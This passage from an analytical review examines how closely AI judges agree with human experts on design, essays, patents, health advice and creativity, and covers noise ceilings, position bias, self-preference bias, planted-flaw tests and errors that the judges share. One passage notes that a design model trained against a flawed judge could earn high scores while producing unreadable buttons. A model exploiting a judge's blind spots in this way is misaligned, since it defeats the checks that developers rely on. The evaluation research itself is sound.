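The off-the-shelf judges look less poor when compared with a ceiling of 61%. HPSv2.1 scored 7 points below another designer, whereas the paper's ceiling implies a gap of 20. The same method gives a ceiling for each criterion, from 58% for colour harmony to 66% for rendered text. The top score on each of those two criteria was 57.1%, which is close to the ceiling for colour harmony but about 9 points below it for rendered text. The two top scores came from different systems, and picking the best of nine on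 only 480 pairs overstates how well they did. Still, these judges seem to be furthest behind on rendered text, which designers could check.

### Rereading the trained model

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the designers' votes. A larger model, left unchanged, turned the brief and the images into lists of numbers, from which the small model learned to predict the winner. Versions that scored each image separately reached at most 58.3%, while a version that took in both together reached 61.1%. The researchers describe this as closing roughly half the gap to a single designer, but it closes nearly the whole gap to the corrected ceiling.

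The 61.1% is probably partly due to luck, because it is the validation result for the best of several versions. When the researchers added the criterion to the text that the same network received, its score fell to 58.6%. The model had also learned from other votes by the designers it had to predict, while the hypothetical sixth designer would know nothing about their habits.

A judge could in principle exceed the ceiling for one more designer, because it could learn what most designers prefer, while a single designer has personal tastes and off days. In the beta-binomial model, the chance that the panel majority matches the majority of all designers is the probability that a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $k+a$ and $5-k+a$ exceeds one half. The last column of the table comes from this probability.

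| Panel vote | Trained model | Sixth designer | Judge that knows what most designers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 65.3% | 74% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 60.0% | 64% | 83% |
| 3–2 | 60.2% | 55% | 63% |
| All pairs | 61.1% | 61% | 76% |

Even the ideal judge disagrees with 5% of unanimous votes, because all five designers occasionally choose an image that most of their colleagues would reject.

The trained model has the clearest room to improve on pairs where the designers all agreed. It got about a third of these wrong, whereas another designer would probably get only about a quarter wrong. Mistakes also matter most on these pairs. If five designers all prefer the bank's white login screen, a judge that picks the dark one has probably missed something.

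When the model switched to judging both images together, its accuracy on unanimous pairs fell from 67.7% to 65.3%, while its accuracy on 3–2 pairs rose from 55.8% to 60.2%. Nearly all of the overall gain therefore came from pairs where one changed vote would reverse the label. The model may have fitted the preferences of these particular panels, or the gain may be due to chance. A company might reasonably prefer the earlier version, which is less accurate overall but more accurate on the pairs where designers all agree.

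A panel's average can be much more reliable than its individual members, as a food-tasting study shows. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 ratings of how closely plant-based foods resembled the animal products they imitate. Individual tasters agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077, and the median taster put 65.0% of pairs of products in the same order as the panel average. But each product had at least 100 ratings, so random differences largely cancelled out. By comparing halves of the panel, the researchers estimated that a model could match the average's order on at most 82.5% of pairs. Their best model scored 66.1% on the pairs that tasters had rated, about the same as the median taster and far below the limit. *TASTE* has only five designers per panel, so its majorities are much noisier and its limit is lower.

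### Close pairs lower the ceiling

The 61% ceiling applies to four fairly strong image models responding to the same brief. The same kinds of people can agree far more often when the pairs differ more in quality. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) paired good and bad examples of visual work, branding, books and technical material. Three experts agreed unanimously on 247 of the 250 pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 53.9% in *TASTE*, chose the experts' favourite in 84% of the visual pairs and in all the others.

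Wu and colleagues take the result as a warning that their pairs were too easy to reveal differences between models. They also found that the better item was listed first in 95.6% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. They shuffled the order before testing the models. If the experts saw the original order, it may also have helped them agree.

Easy pairs also help to explain the 76.6% agreement that Huang and colleagues reported for newer judges on app designs, and the size of the effect can be estimated. The ratings of their eleven models show how often designers would prefer the higher-rated model in each of the 55 possible match-ups. On this rating scale, the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference of $d$ is

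$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The average over all match-ups is about 69%, so if the comparisons were spread evenly, a judge that knew only which model had made each design and how the models ranked would have agreed with designers about 69% of the time. The real judges did better without that information, so they were clearly responding to quality. But much of their agreement could have come from telling strong models from weak ones, so their 76.6% does not show that they would do well on pairs as close as those in *TASTE*. Nobody has reported testing them on those pairs.

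### Voting cycles and rival camps

Agreement could be low because designers share a weak common preference but vary a lot individually, or because they fall into rival camps, such as one that likes plain designs and another that likes ornate ones. Zhu and colleagues claim to rule out rival camps by counting *voting cycles*, in which one majority prefers image A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

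If five people rank four images at random, a cycle appears in 21.1% of cases. The researchers argue that camps would raise this rate and a weak shared order would lower it. Across the nine criteria, the rate ranged from 6.2% to 15.0%, and it was significantly below 21.1% for four of them.

The argument fails because opposed camps need not produce cycles. Suppose three designers rank four images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The larger camp wins every vote between two images 3–2, so the majority order is A, B, C, D. The larger camp likewise wins every vote whenever five designers form two camps and each camp shares one order. A cycle needs at least three different orders. A panel split into two such camps would therefore have a cycle rate of zero, which would count as especially good evidence of shared taste under the test.

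A low cycle rate is evidence against random ranking, but it cannot distinguish camps from a weak shared order. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves that in very large groups choosing among three options, completely random rankings produce the most cycles of any population, unless the population's own majority preferences already form a cycle. Almost any structure in people's preferences, including camps, therefore makes cycles rarer in such groups. The proof does not carry over directly to panels of five, and the paper gives an example in which a small sample from a structured population has many more cycles than random rankings would produce.

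Camps can even make cycles impossible. Suppose designers place the four images on a line from plain to ornate, and each likes an image less the further it is from their favourite point. If everyone has such preferences, which economists call *single-peaked*, an odd-sized panel never produces a cycle, even if its members are split between the two ends of the line. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, discuss an earlier simulation in which cycles became less likely as more voters had single-peaked preferences.

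The agreement figures are more informative about camps than the cycles are. In the example with opposite orders, four of the ten twosomes have a tau of 1 and the other six have a tau of -1, so the average is -0.2. The real average was 0.152, which rules out camps that disagree about everything. It does not rule out milder ones. If a camp of three and a camp of two had completely unrelated tastes, and designers within each camp had an average tau of 0.38, the overall average would be

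$$\frac{4 \times 0.38 + 6 \times 0}{10} = 0.152$$

A more direct test would check whether the same designers keep siding with each other from one brief to the next. Zhu and colleagues did compare every two designers on each panel, and found one designer per panel who stood apart. On the aesthetics panel, the two designers who agreed least included that person on all five criteria. On the other panel, the same was true on three of the four criteria. This looks more like one unusual member per panel than two camps, and it supports the researchers' conclusion better than the cycles do. But those two designers may have had distinctive tastes or may have been less consistent, and we can't tell which from the votes because nobody judged the same pair of designs twice.

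## Whether design is harder to judge than other professional work

When two designers compare the same pair of screens or posters, they agree about 58% to 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Professionals in other fields also disagree often, though usually less than designers do. AI judges often fall short of these professionals by about as much as they fall short of designers. It is hard to tell how much of the lower agreement among designers comes from design itself, because studies in other fields used different scales and often easier comparisons.

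### Finished work from 44 occupations

The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from occupations such as law, nursing and engineering, and published 220 of them. For each task, experts in the occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

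An AI judge based on GPT-5 then made the same comparisons. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures give half credit for some disagreements. A verdict scores 1 if it favours the AI model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's score $H$ and the judge's score $A$,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H - A|$$

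A judge that calls a tie when the expert names a winner therefore gets half a point.

The experts also disagreed in a follow-up. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

Many of the tasks called for slides, PDFs or other formatted documents, and the experts often considered style and appearance as well as accuracy. Breaking down the judge's agreement with the experts by file type would be a good test of whether visual work is harder to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues report each AI model's win rate against the professionals by occupation and file type, but they report the judge's agreement only by model. They also left out 12 tasks that the judge could not grade reliably, partly because missing fonts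 changed how some documents looked.

### Student essays

University marking is closer to absolute scoring. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* covers 761 psychology essays that 125 students submitted at three British universities. The human marks came from the universities' normal marking process. The AI judges were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tried 27 prompts on about a fifth of the essays and kept the best prompt for each model. They then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

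The combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The five possible classes ranged from a First to a fail. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33 respectively.

The same models marked the same subject, so the gap between universities must come from something else, such as the assignments, the students or local marking habits. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between fields, so a single number for "essays" or "design" can hide a lot of variation.

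OpRaise did not have a second person mark the essays independently. It notes that two human markers often agree only moderately, and judges the Cambridge result close to what two people would be expected to reach. The AI models agreed with each other much more closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair, so they seem to share a way of marking that differs from the universities'.

### Scores squeezed towards the middle

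The models all tended to avoid high and low marks. On average, every model gave several points less than a person when the person's mark was 75, and several points more when it was 50. ai@cam's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) warns that relying on such marks would lead to "homogenised" grading.

Some of this would happen even if the models used the full range of marks. Let $h$ be the human mark, $\bar h$ and $\bar a$ the average human and AI marks, $r$ the correlation between them, and $c$ the spread of the AI marks divided by the spread of the human marks. If the relationship is a straight line, then

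$$\text{expected AI mark} = \bar a + r\,c\,(h - \bar h)$$

Suppose human and AI marks both average 62, the correlation between them is 0.6, and the AI marks have 70% of the human spread. An essay that a person marks at 75 would get about 67.5 from the AI judge on average. If the AI marks had the full human spread, the essay would still get only 69.8. Most of the drop therefore comes from the imperfect correlation, and would also appear with a second human marker who had the same correlation with the first.

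The spread of the AI marks is better evidence that they bunch near the middle. In OpRaise, their spread ranged from 47% of the human spread for Gemini at Cambridge to 82% for Claude at Nottingham. A marker who is unsure what another marker will give can reduce their average error by staying near the middle, so a narrow spread isn't always a mistake. But a university that used such marks would award too few Firsts and fail too few students.

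Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in biology in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They used 50 first-year essays with a wide range of marks, and had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark them on the seven criteria that the original markers had used. In some tests, they also gave the models human marks, with or without written feedback.

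The average AI mark was between 3.6 points below and 7.3 points above the human average of 66.1, depending on the model and the test. The gaps for individual essays were larger, from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it. Giving the AI human marks and feedback helped only a little, and not consistently. On individual criteria, the spread of the AI marks was between 28% and 76% of the spread of the human marks.

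The paper's statistical model predicts that an AI judge would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 (16 points more) and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80 (13 points less). A 30-point difference in the human mark therefore changes the predicted AI mark by about one point, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that the AI models broadly distinguish better essays from weaker ones. If the AI marks followed the human ones so loosely, stretching them over a wider range would not help much.

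However, only one academic marked each essay, so some of the mismatch may come from lenient or inconsistent markers. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing AI judges with a consensus mark instead.

AI judges can also squeeze design scores toward the middle of the scale. The judge in *TO-Agents*, for example, gave middling scores to one set of engineering designs. If a bank accepts only login screens that score 8 or more, and its judge rarely scores above 7, the bank will reject nearly every screen, even if the judge ranks them well.

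### Patent drafts

The results for patents depend heavily on the criterion. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with one patent attorney on 22 drafts. Both scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria, and the AI judge's scores were averaged over five runs.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Average error | Judge's average minus attorney's |
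|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to the patent office's objections | 0.04 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

The judge's scores for the strength of the claims, which set out what the patent would protect, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the attorney's. Yet the two sets of scores were closer than on any other criterion, differing by an average of 0.32 points. This can happen if the attorney and the judge both gave nearly every draft a similar score, because correlation depends on variation between drafts. With 22 drafts, a correlation of 0.10 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.5.

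Agreement was highest on the figures, the most visual part of a patent. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI judges do badly on anything visual, although a clear technical drawing is quite different from an attractive poster. The judge also scored the figures far too high. On every quality except the claims, its average error equals the average amount by which it scored above the attorney, so it almost never scored a draft lower than the attorney did.

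Koike-Akino and colleagues had only one attorney, so nobody knows whether a second one would have matched the first any better.

### Experts and the general public

AI judges may also disagree with professionals because developers often train AI models on the preferences of ordinary users. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues tested this idea on health advice in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answer in their own field, and ten members of the public did the same for each field. GPT-4 was the AI judge.

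| Who agrees with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the public | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and the public | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's judgments were clearly closer to the public's. In its explanations, GPT-4 often equated detail with clarity, while the experts wanted advice that a patient could follow. It also missed some dangers. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms.

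GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers compared one GPT-4 verdict with one group verdict on each of the 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one question per field. A group verdict is easier to match than one person's, so the gap between GPT-4 and another expert may be larger than the table shows.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024). They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets of human judgments about language, covering tasks such as translation, summaries and conversation. On datasets with graded scores, every model correlated better on average with non-experts than with experts.

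This comparison is weaker than the health study because it covers different datasets, and researchers may recruit experts mainly for harder tasks. One dataset on conversation safety has both expert and crowdworker labels. GPT-4o agreed poorly with both groups, with kappas of -0.20 and -0.22, and the other models were not consistently closer to the crowdworkers than to the experts.

### The studies side by side

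The table brings these results together with the main design studies. Percentages are agreement rates unless the table says otherwise.

| Work and study | AI judge and people | People with each other | Possible verdicts | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App screens, Peng and colleagues | 57.7% | 62.4% | 2 | 20 designers | GPT-5 (2025) |
| Posters and logos, Zhu and colleagues | 54.3%, with the panel majority | 57.6% | 2 | 10 designers | HPSv2.1, best of nine (2026) |
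| Interactive web pages, Li and colleagues | 70.3% | 84.6%, a person with the final labels | 3 | Annotators with software backgrounds | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
| Look of web pages, Deng and colleagues | Correlation of 0.50–0.57 | About 0.49, estimated | 1 to 5 | 44 designers | Seven leading models (2026) |
| Work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues | 65.7%, with half credit | 70.8%, with half credit | 3 | Experts in each occupation | GPT-5 (2025) |
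| Psychology essays, OpRaise | 35–63% | Not measured | 5 | University markers | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
| Biology essays, Kay and colleagues | From 24 marks too low to 21 too high | Not measured | Marks out of 100 | One academic per essay | ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant (2026) |
| Patent drafts, Koike-Akino and colleagues | Correlation of 0.72 | Not measured | 1 to 10, on five qualities | One attorney | Patent-review judge (2026) |
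| Diet advice, Szymanski and colleagues | 68% | 75% | 2 | 10 dietitians | GPT-4 (2024) |
| Mental health advice, Szymanski and colleagues | 64% | 72% | 2 | 10 psychologists | GPT-4 (2024) |
| Eight language datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues | Average correlation of 0.55 | 0.68, a person with the group | Graded scales | Experts or non-experts | GPT-4o (2024) |

The last row is the average over the eight graded datasets for which Bavaresco and colleagues give a figure for human agreement. That figure compares one person with a group that apparently includes that person, so it is probably too high, like the original human ceiling in *TASTE*.

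### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The percentages in the second column depend partly on how many verdicts were possible and how near misses were counted, so a higher figure for web pages than for psychology essays doesn't by itself show that AI judges are better at web pages. In *DesignPref*, agreement was much lower when designers also had to agree on how much better a screen was. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports the same agreement figures as *DesignPref*, but adds that Krippendorff's alpha for the same four-way choices rises from 0.104 to 0.265 if near misses are treated as smaller disagreements.

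Agreement by chance also varies. For degree classes, it depends on how many essays fall into each class. If half of all essays get an Upper Second, a quarter get a First and a quarter get a Lower Second, two markers who assign grades at random in those proportions will agree on 37.5% of essays. A match of 35% could therefore be no better than guessing, although the weighted kappa of 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan suggests the AI marks there contained some information.

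In *GDPval*, two graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would score about 56% agreement because of the half credit. Some of the AI models were also easy to beat. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose the professional could agree with the experts on up to 87.5% of those comparisons without examining the work. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, both between experts and between experts and the judge.

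Ties also affect agreement. *WebDevJudge* allowed them, and GPT-4.1 missed most of them. In the studies of app screens and posters, designers had to pick a winner even when they saw no real difference.

Finally, some pairs were much closer in quality than others. The designers in *TASTE* compared images from four strong models released within a few months of each other. The dietitians and psychologists compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model. Some of their higher agreement probably comes from easier choices.

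### The gap between judges and other people

Comparing the judge with people within each row avoids some of these problems because both usually graded the same work on the same scale. The judge's agreement was below human agreement by 4.7 percentage points on app screens, 5.1 on work from 44 occupations, 7 on diet advice and 8 on mental health advice. By this measure, app design is not unusually hard for AI judges.

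A fairer comparison also allows for chance. The share of human agreement beyond chance that the judge reached is

$$\frac{\text{judge's agreement} - \text{chance}}{\text{human agreement} - \text{chance}}$$

With chance at 50%, AI judges reach 62% of the corrected human ceiling for app screens, 72% for diet advice and 64% for mental health advice. For *GDPval*, they reach between about 66% and 75%, depending on whether chance is closer to 56% or 50%. These figures are rough, but similar enough to suggest that design is not a special case. The figure for posters and logos is lower, at nearly 40%, but the judges in that study were small models.

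The low scores on design therefore mostly reflect low agreement between designers. GPT-5 disagreed with a designer on 42.3% of app screens, but another designer would have disagreed on 37.6%. For diet advice, the figures are 32% and 25%. Interactive web pages are the main exception. People agreed closely with the labels there, which means that much of GPT-4.1's lower score came from judging less accurately than people, though mainly on pages where working features mattered more than looks.

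It is unclear whether designers disagree with each other more than other professionals do. Experts who scored business ideas for Hirota and colleagues often had an alpha close to zero, well below the 0.25 for designers comparing app screens. But the experts in *PRBench* reached a kappa of 0.589 when they checked professional reasoning against a rubric. Agreement may depend as much on how specific the question is as on the field.

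Most of the human comparisons in the table also use AI judges that are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The exception is the study by Deng and colleagues, in which leading models from 2026 did about as well as another designer. A direct test would have the same current models judge several kinds of professional work, using the same set of possible verdicts and pairs that are similarly close in quality. The *GDPval* comparisons could serve as a first version of this test if OpenAI published the agreement rates by file type.

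## Whether the disagreement is bias or taste

An AI judge and a designer may choose different screens for several reasons. The judge may have guessed on a close pair and would choose differently next time. It may have a taste of its own, such as a steady preference for dark screens, that some designers share. Or it may be biased, meaning it keeps erring in the same direction and people can show the error without appealing to taste. For example, preferring a bank's dark login screen may be a matter of taste, but overlooking an unreadable button on that screen is a mistake.

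Averaging helps with only some of these errors. Suppose $k$ judges each score a screen $m$ times. Let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance of the error that changes with every verdict, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance due to each judge's own taste, and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the error that all the judges share. If the three are independent, the average score has an error variance of

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}$$

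If each variance is 1, a single verdict has an error variance of 3. Averaging ten verdicts from the same judge reduces it to 2.1, and averaging one verdict from each of ten judges reduces it to 1.2. More verdicts can't reduce it below 1, because every judge makes the shared error.

A shared error can do more damage in training. If a developer rewards a design model for high scores from a judge that overlooks unreadable buttons, nothing in the training discourages such buttons. They may even become more common if they tend to appear alongside something the judge scores highly. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk for judges that read images, although they did not train a model to test it.

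Researchers can tell bias from taste in three main ways. They can change something irrelevant to a design's quality and see whether the AI judge's verdict changes, plant a known flaw and see whether the judge detects it, or test the judge only on designs about which professionals are unanimous.

### Changing something irrelevant

The simplest change is to swap the order of two designs. If the verdict changes, the reason can't be taste, but it could be indecision. A judge guessing at random would follow position about half the time, so the results that Zhu and colleagues reported for posters and logos are clear evidence of bias only for the models that followed it much more often than that.

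The effects of length and authorship are harder to isolate. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which judges scored longer answers higher even when the extra text added nothing. They also tested whether 20 models favour their own answers. Such a preference could matter in design too, because a company may use the same model to make screens and to judge them.

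A model that picks its own answer may have written the better one. To allow for this, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every model's answers to 100 written tasks, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally rated ones in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which they measured by having models compare two other models' answers, one of them designated as the target.

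| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | -22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer. The bias can change between versions of a model, since the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 had a difference of about 23 points.

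Some of the measured bias may be taste, because subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. They define the baseline to include every pair of answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after the swap, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes short answers and also writes them would seem to favour itself even if it couldn't tell which answer was its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that the style of the answers affects self-preference.

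Another weakness is that the quality scores came from AI judges. When three experts grouped similar answers by quality, their groups matched the automated labels of equal or unequal quality on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases. A cleaner test would keep the answer the same and change only the author's name.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose a winner on each of five qualities and then take the majority, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tried this on. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

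### Planting a known flaw

Planting a flaw in a design creates a right answer, which ordinary design comparisons lack. Haraguchi, Mitani and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Can GPTs Evaluate Graphic Design Based on Design Principles?*, making 600 damaged copies of 100 banner and poster templates. They moved text sideways in half of the copies to disturb its alignment, and changed the font size in the other half, which affected overlap and white space. They applied each kind of damage at three strengths.

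Sixty crowdworkers rated the designs from 1 to 10, with five ratings per design for each principle. GPT-4o also rated each design five times. Its average scores correlated more closely with the crowdworkers' ratings than scores from older formulas did, for all three principles and at every level of damage. The correlation tended to rise with the level of damage. GPT-4o struggled with slight differences that the formulas could detect from each element's exact coordinates.

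Some of the rise may be a statistical effect. Larger flaws probably spread the scores more widely, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation even if the judge is no more accurate. GPT-4o's five scores for a design also varied less than five people's scores, and the researchers count this in its favour. But GPT-4o's scores all came from one model, while the scores from five different people vary because of taste as well as inconsistency. Consistency also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since it could miss the same small flaw all five times.

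Later studies tested models on more kinds of flaws and had them locate each one. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* altered professional designs at random and had people decide by majority whether each change harmed the design. GPT-5 gave the right yes-or-no answer 72.5% of the time. When it had to draw a box around the flaw, its box and the correct one shared less than 20% of their combined area on average. Training on such flaws raised this overlap for a much smaller Qwen model from 5% to 22%, slightly above GPT-5's, so some of this weakness comes from a lack of relevant training.

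*Through the PRISM* (Gandhi, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models rated posters altered to break one design principle at a time, for instance by putting text about a dolphin show with pictures of wristwatches. People mostly marked down the broken principle and rated the others near neutral. GPT-4o gave the altered posters lower ratings but did not separate the principles, and the ratings from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL changed little. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw the two versions side by side while the models rated each poster separately.

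These models are old by late 2026 standards, but newer ones still miss many visible faults. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) added faults to phone screens by changing their code, such as text running off the edge or one square-cornered button among round ones. A judge saw only a screenshot and had to draw a box around anything wrong. The test also included 607 clean screens, because a judge could find every fault simply by flagging everything.

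| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Out-of-style elements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% |
| ProofJudge, a small model trained on such faults | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% |

In a separate test, leading models found 47% to 72% of text layout faults, including nearly every word broken in the middle. They did worst at spotting a single icon taken from a different icon set, finding only 5% to 19% of these, although many such icons look normal to anyone who doesn't know the conventions of the phone's design system.

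Taste doesn't easily explain these misses. When Sun and colleagues asked general design questions in words, the leading models answered at least 28 of 31 correctly. When a red box marked the defect, they named it in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. The models often knew the rule but didn't notice that a screen broke it. A check by hand found 85 labeling errors in 481 items, but removing those items barely changed the results. The main comparison covers only models, so it doesn't show how many of the faults a designer would have caught.

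### Looking at unanimous verdicts

Planted flaws can differ from those in real work. Unanimous votes avoid this problem because researchers can collect them on ordinary designs. A difference in taste alone is unlikely to explain why a judge disagrees with a whole panel.

How strong this evidence is depends on the size of the panel. The beta-binomial model used earlier for posters and logos can also describe the 20 designers whom Peng and colleagues recruited to compare app screens. Two of them agreed 62.4% of the time, which gives $a \approx 1.52$. After $n$ designers have all chosen the same screen, the chance that another designer would choose it too is

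$$\frac{n+a}{n+2a}$$

Another designer would agree with a unanimous panel of five on 81% of pairs, and with a unanimous panel of 20 on 93%. An AI judge's error rate on pairs where a panel of five was unanimous should therefore be compared with 19%, not zero.

Unanimous pairs also tend to be easy ones. A judge that does badly on them, like the small Qwen model that was wrong on 16% of the visual pairs Wu and colleagues collected, has a real problem. But a judge that does well on them may still do no better than chance on closer pairs.

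### Same total, different reasons

An AI judge can also agree with professionals for the wrong reasons. Suppose a designer scores login screens only on layout and the judge scores them only on colour. If the quality of layout and colour correlates at 0.7 across the screens, the two sets of scores will also correlate at 0.7, which would look like fairly good agreement even though the judge never considered layout.

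The agreement disappears when a design's layout and colours differ in quality. Planting a flaw creates this difference deliberately, by spoiling the layout and leaving the colours alone. Training a model against the judge can also create it, because the model can earn higher scores by improving the colours while the layouts get worse.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of AI-generated images on overall quality and on six attributes, including aesthetics, style, anatomy and whether the requested objects were present. Several models then made the same comparisons.

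The paper overstates the agreement when it describes the models as well aligned with people on overall quality. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings and a kappa of only 0.18 on a five-level scale. Only one person rated each pair, so the study can't show how closely a second person would have matched the first.

People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except whether the objects were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated strongly with that attribute too. Several of people's attribute ratings were clearly related to each other, while GPT-4o's were only weakly related.

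This doesn't necessarily mean that the models were wrong. People may have rated an image's style and anatomy more highly because they liked the image overall, in which case GPT-4o's separate ratings could be the more independent ones. Random error would also weaken the links. If two ratings have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

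With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

The simpler checks in the same study are more convincing because they had right answers. Guessing would be correct about half the time.

| Check | Person | Best off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 52.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75.2% (GPT-4o) |
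| Is the image in the stated style? | 79% | 62.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |

The models often marked bodies that were running or kicking a ball as impossible. This is a bias in the strict sense, so averaging more verdicts from these models would not remove it. Training helped a small model judge positions and style, but raised its accuracy on anatomy only to 57.6%.

A judge's written reasons may not reveal the problem either. Khan and colleagues planted errors in more than 4,000 images and answers and tested leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In some settings the judges missed more than half of the errors. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. Deng and colleagues found a related mismatch when they had models diagnose and then repair damaged web pages. Correct diagnoses tended to go with successful repairs, but models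 sometimes repaired a page after misdiagnosing it or failed to repair one they had diagnosed correctly.

### Errors that the judges share

If each model had its own taste, a company could reduce the problem by averaging several models' judgments. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, which used six fairly small models from different companies, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

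The researchers first asked the models how important 26 standards were for judging creativity. Earlier research had found that people use all 26. On average, the models treated 17 as important. They gave most weight to novelty and least to context, such as whether a product has a famous brand or is fashionable. Each model weighted the standards differently. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast counted 20 as important, while Gemini counted only 11.

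The models' actual ratings were much more alike than these profiles suggest. Three trained people and the six models rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace and environmental problems. The models' correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, with a mean of 0.458. Averaging the six models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.50, slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's alone.

The small gain from averaging shows roughly how similar the models were. If $k$ judges have equally spread scores, a mean correlation of $\bar r$ with people and a mean correlation of $c$ with each other, then their average correlates with people at

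$$\bar r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

Setting this to 0.50 gives $c \approx 0.81$. The models therefore agreed with each other far more than with people, much as the AI markers did on psychology essays. Even with many more similar models, the correlation would rise only to about $0.458/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 0.51$. Unless the human ratings were very noisy, most of the mismatch comes from something the models share.

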